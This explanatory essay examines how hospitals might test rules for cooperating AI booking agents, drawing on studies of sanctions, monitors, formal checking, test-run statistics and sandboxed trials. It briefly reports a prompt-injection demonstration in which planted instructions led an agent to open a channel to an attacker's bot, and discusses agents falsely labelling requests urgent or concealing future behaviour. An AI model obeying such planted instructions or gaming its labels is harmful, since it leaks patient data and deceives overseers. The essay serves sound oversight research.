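| The rules survive new members and changed incentives | Compliance before and after the hospitals replace every agent, and before and after a false "urgent" label becomes more valuable |
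| People can inspect and reverse the rules | Share of planted errors that staff catch, and time from a repeal to the last booking under the old rule |

The percentage of valid rules can be misleading. If nineteen of twenty rules are valid but the twentieth makes agents unlawfully post diagnoses on every urgent request, the group still scores 95%. The hospitals should therefore also count the bookings that agents make under each invalid rule. A language model would be a cheaper judge than three lawyers. However, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that a model acting as judge may make the same errors as the agents it evaluates.

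For sanctions, the hospitals need both shares in the table. Let d be the probability that a false "urgent" label brings the sanction S, and f the probability that an honest one does. With C and B as the returns from complying and cheating, honesty pays only if C − fS > B − dS, or

(d − f)S > B − C.

In the earlier example, an agent gained 4 by cheating. A sanction of 5 with d at 90% deters cheating if monitors never punish honest agents (f = 0), but no longer does once f reaches 10%. Most punishments could also fall on honest agents. If 50 of 1,000 urgent labels are false, monitors with these rates would punish agents for 45 false labels and 95 honest ones.

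Planted breaches let the hospitals measure the detection rate, d, because they know how many breaches were planted. If monitors catch 90 of 100, the true rate is probably between about 83% and 94%, assuming real breaches are no harder to spot than planted ones.

A rule's survival is desirable only if the rule is good, and a bad practice such as posting diagnoses might also outlast every agent that started it. The hospitals could therefore make some changes that should leave a rule intact and others that should lead the agents to amend it. Opening a second scanner, for example, would make rationing unnecessary, so the agents should amend the rationing rule.

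To test whether people can inspect the system, Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a completed piece of work, including where someone could have intervened, and measuring their accuracy and speed. They also suggest planting errors among the decisions sent to reviewers for approval and comparing how many they catch under a normal workload and with ample time. Reversal needs a separate test because an old rule may persist in an agent's memory or in a stored routine after the hospitals repeal it. Since repeal can't undo a disclosure, a short delay before each post appears would give staff a chance to stop the post.

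### Separating the rules from everything else

A group with rules may do better than one without them only because its agents exchange more messages or make more calls to a model. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, used two comparisons to rule this out. One pits a weaker model with an institution against a stronger model without it, giving both the same number of calls. The other keeps the institution's procedure but breaks the signal it relies on. If τ⁺ is the gain with a sound signal and τ⁻ the gain with a broken one, the part that the signal explains is

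Γ = τ⁺ − τ⁻.

In the scanner example, the hospitals could shuffle a monitor's reports among the bookings. If false labels still became as rare as they do with accurate reports, accurate detection couldn't be the reason they became rare.

One of Han's experiments used a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards. Each worker agent saw only some of the cards and copied them into records. Software checked every record against its card and merged the valid ones into a public table, from which a final agent chose the answer. With this arrangement, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B without it by 58 percentage points, with five calls each. The advantage depended on how many of the decisive clues reached the table:

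| Cards dealt | Decisive clues covered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 workers with 2 cards each | 35.7% | 26% |
| 3 workers with 4 cards each | 76.0% | 96% |
| 4 workers with 4 different cards each | 100% | 100% |

A second experiment used a false record in the correct format. Checking records against the original cards raised the share of correct answers by 50 percentage points compared with checking only their format. For the hospitals, a format check would confirm that the consent field contains an entry, but not that the patient consented.

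Han also simulated reporters that could gain by lying. Auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. But when audits couldn't detect fabrications, accuracy didn't change at any of the four sanction sizes tested. That follows almost directly from the design, since a sanction that never takes effect can't change anything. This case corresponds to d and f both being zero in the formula above.

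Better models can make some institutions unnecessary. In three other environments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with working signals than with broken ones, because it could work out the same information from the raw records. DeepSeek V3.2 did much better with working signals. These tests measured whether agents found the right answer, so they don't show that a more capable agent would need fewer rules against cheating.

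### The same agents under different rules

Another design keeps what the agents want fixed and changes only the rules. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, did this with a market of four buyers and four sellers. The buyers valued the product at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent could trade once per period. The largest possible gain comes from three trades, and equals (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120. The table shows how much of it the agents achieved under each rule, with ten markets of five periods for each combination of model and rule:

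| Trading rule | All models | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software matches sealed bids and offers | 88.6% | 98.2% | 92.3% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Agents arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 74.8% | 68.2% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 85.8% | 68.0% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
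| Random pairs make one proposal each | 56.4% | 57.1% | 54.4% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

Part of a poor result can come from the rule itself, whatever the agents do. If every agent in the random pairs proposed its true value or cost, the average gain over all possible pairings would be 101.25, or 84.4% of the maximum, because some pairings rule out good trades. Random pairing therefore accounts for about 16 of the 44 percentage points lost, and the agents' proposals account for the other 28. A hospital comparing booking rules would need a similar benchmark before blaming the agents for a poor result.

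The rules also changed how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers received 83.7% when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers did. A booking rule could fill more slots overall while moving some from one hospital to another, so the hospitals should measure each hospital's share as well as the total. Chupilkin tested only one set of values and costs, so the percentages may differ in other markets.

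Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, varied the structure of the group more widely. They turned seven historical governments into ways of organising agents and compared them with a single agent. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, of some of these arrangements on 23 short tasks such as drafting emails and managing calendars:

| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
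|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Mongol Empire (a chain of specialists) | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang dynasty (a reviewer can send plans back) | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Edo Japan (separate domains work in parallel) | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| United States (five successive reviews) | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |

The gap between the best and worst of the eight arrangements was 57 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model, and each model had a different best arrangement. The Tang arrangement failed with Kimi because the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps. On a second benchmark of 104 longer tasks, the gaps were only 8 to 12 points.

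Fei and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the differences may be chance. With 23 tasks, one task falling from full marks to zero lowers the average by 4.3 points. Besides structure, the arrangements differed in their character prompts and in their number of agents, which ranged from one to ten. A control with a reviewer that rejected plans at random would have shown whether the quality of the review mattered. Still, the reversals are large enough that the hospitals shouldn't assume a rulebook tested on one model will work on another.

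### Matched populations and MoltJournal

Törnberg proposes a research programme in which matched populations of agents, with the same models, tasks and resources, work under different rules. Researchers would repeat each trial and also test rules in combination, because one rule can undermine another. With two rules, this takes four versions of the institution. The table gives invented results for the scanner:

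| False "urgent" labels per 100 requests | Raters see one another's ratings | Raters work independently |
|---|---|---|
| No credits for reviewing | 20 | 14 |
| Credits for reviewing | 15 | 16 |

Used alone, one rule reduces the number of false labels by 5 and the other by 6. If these effects added up, using both rules would leave 9 false labels, but it leaves 16. The credits may have encouraged hasty reviews that nobody corrected once the raters worked separately. Hospitals that tested each rule only on its own would have adopted both and got a worse result than either rule gives alone.

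Törnberg wants researchers to measure what a group of agents can do separately from whether it stays within its authorised purposes. To measure what the group can do, they could use tasks with checkable answers or manuscripts with known errors. To test whether it stays within its purposes, they would watch for unauthorised coordination and try to provoke it. He notes that such experiments can show whether agents keep to their objectives, but not whether those objectives are legitimate.

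His journal for research agents, MoltJournal, is meant to make such work possible. Its rules are in a versioned, machine-readable constitution, and a public log records activities and decisions. Each agent's operator stays accountable over time, and the journal records which model produced each contribution. The paper reports no experimental results, so it gives no evidence that these rules improve reviews or keep agents within their limits.

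Han, Chupilkin, and Fei and colleagues all gave their agents rules that people had written. A test of agent-made rules could start by letting several groups of booking agents write their own, and then compare fresh groups under five conditions:

- no rules;
- rules that the group writes itself;
- rules inherited from an earlier group;
- rules that hospital staff wrote;
- inherited rules with the sanctions switched off.

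If inherited rules worked as well as a group's own, the hospitals could review one good set and reuse it. If a group's own rules worked better, drafting them might matter, perhaps because it adapts the rules to the group. The last condition would show whether agents follow the text or respond to the sanctions.

### What formal checking can and can't prove

Formal checking examines a written rulebook exhaustively, whereas experiments sample behaviour. In *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, De Vos, Fornara and colleagues separate three questions about a policy. These are whether the policy represents what the people concerned need (validation), whether the interactions as designed respect it (verification), and whether actual behaviour departs from it (compliance). Formal checking is best suited to verification.

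Suppose a rule allows an agent to post a diagnosis if "the patient's consent has been recorded". The possible events are recording consent, withdrawing it and posting. A model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events, would find this one:

1. Staff record the patient's consent.
2. The patient withdraws it.
3. The agent posts the diagnosis.

The third step satisfies the rule because someone did record the consent. If the hospitals change the condition to "consent is currently in force", the checker can prove that no sequence of permitted events leads to a post without current consent, which no number of test runs could prove. Long rulebooks are much harder to check, because every yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states. Three facts give 8 states and thirty give about a billion.

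The proof assumes that the consent file is accurate, though an agent might record consent that the patient never gave. It also assumes that every disclosure goes through the board. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an OpenClaw agent open a new Telegram connection and accept messages from the attacker's bot. A proof about the board wouldn't cover disclosures made through such a channel.

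A proof also constrains agents only where software applies the rule, as a consent filter on the board would. If the rule is "label a scan urgent only if delay could cause serious harm", the label depends on what a model counts as serious. A checker can prove that this rule is consistent with the others, but the hospitals would have to test the model to learn how it classifies an elderly patient who has fallen.

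Designers can set up agents so that proofs cover more of their behaviour. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues favour agents with narrow permissions and interfaces that specify what kinds of data go in and out. A booking agent that could send only a slot number and an urgency score would have fewer ways to reveal a diagnosis, but it could not explain an unusual case.

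De Vos and colleagues also note that the formal version of a policy may omit something the original allowed, such as posting a diagnosis in an emergency that the law exempts. The hospitals should then correct the rulebook rather than the agent.

### How many test runs are enough?

Suppose the booking agents go through 300 independent test runs without one unlawful post. If the true breach rate per run were r, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. At r = 1% this is about 5%, so the hospitals can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For n clean runs, the upper limit is

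1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Independent runs without a breach | Upper limit on the breach rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At fifty urgent requests a day, a 1% breach rate would mean one breach every other day. To show that the agents breach the rule less than once a year, the hospitals would need about 55,000 runs without a breach. If one run does contain a breach, establishing the same 1% limit takes 473 runs instead of about 300.

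Independence is the harder condition to meet. If the 300 runs consist of 10 scenarios repeated 30 times, and the agents behave the same way each time, the hospitals have learned only as much as from 10 runs. The upper limit is then 26%. In practice, repeats are usually only partly alike. With m runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ between them, the formula for votes by similar agents gives a rough effective number of runs:

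n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 30 repeats per scenario and a correlation of 0.5 between them, 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent runs, and the upper limit is about 14%. New scenarios therefore add more information than repeats. Some repeats are still necessary because a group of agents can start from exactly the same state and end up with different outcomes, as Reid and colleagues note. Han accounted for such correlation by calculating uncertainty from whole scenarios, questions or clusters of related questions instead of individual answers.

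New scenarios don't remove the dependence that comes from agents sharing a model. If the model misreads consent forms in one language and the tests include no forms in that language, all 300 runs can pass even though every agent on that model has the same fault. The limit also applies only to cases like those in the tests, and a person who wants the agents to fail can keep searching for an unusual request that makes them do so.

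Agents may also have a clean record whether or not enforcement works. Han put language-model agents in the position of the simulated reporters, and they never misreported in 2,400 decisions. If the decisions were independent, that would put the misreporting rate below about 0.13%. But because the agents were honest in every condition, the experiment couldn't show whether audits or sanctions made a difference. The hospitals would have to test monitoring with planted breaches or with agents instructed to cheat.

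### Staged trials and sandboxes

Hospitals could not collect all this evidence before the agents start work, but they could extend the agents' powers as the evidence accumulates. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox, a closed test environment, with few agents and few permitted actions, then making the tests more realistic. Testers should also deliberately cause faults, such as delayed replies, corrupted messages and contradictory results from tools, to see whether the group contains them or makes them worse.

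The scanner case adds a difficulty because no hospital can inspect the other two agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations in this position agree to test their agents together in a shared environment. If that isn't possible, a hospital can test its agent against imitations of the others, but the results then depend on how well it has guessed their design. Even in joint tests, an agent may conceal what it will do later.

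*Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, from the AI policy organisation Partnership on AI, also recommends sandboxes, along with testbeds. It proposes that regulators supervise them and use the results to decide what rules to write, whereas in Reid and colleagues' version, the organisations themselves use the tests to decide whether a system is ready. It argues that governments should gather evidence before they pass prescriptive regulation, and lists 12 main research questions and 45 narrower ones.

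The two approaches could support each other. Hospitals that want to use the system have a reason to judge their own results generously, and a regulator could check those results. Reid and colleagues also observe that organisations rarely publish the failures they catch internally. A supervised sandbox would let a regulator see those failures. The regulator might not know which mistakes on a scanner matter most, but the hospitals do.

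A staged trial for the scanner could look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Stage | What the agents may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Nothing yet | A checker finds no permitted path to an unlawful post |
| Sandbox | Book scans for fictional patients | No unlawful post in 3,000 different scenarios, including faults |
| Joint shadow trial | Propose bookings while staff make the real ones | Staff catch at least 95% of planted errors under a normal workload |
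| Limited use | Make bookings that staff can reverse | A repealed rule stops affecting bookings within an hour |
| Wider use | Pass everyday rules, which take effect after a day | Results stay close to those of earlier stages |

A condition for returning to an earlier stage is just as necessary. If an unlawful post occurred during limited use, for example, the hospitals could return the agents to the sandbox until the cause was found. Staff would need the authority to stop the agents and undo their bookings.

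Old results also lose value as conditions change. Reid and colleagues give the example of a reservation agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of others, then faces dozens of competitors six months later. They recommend updating the test environment regularly and comparing an agent with its own earlier behaviour. Fei and colleagues' results are also a reason to retest after any model change. If each of the three hospitals changed its agent's model twice a year, on different dates, the group would change every two months on average, perhaps before the last round of tests had finished. The hospitals could avoid this by agreeing to update on the same dates, although an urgent security fix might not be able to wait.
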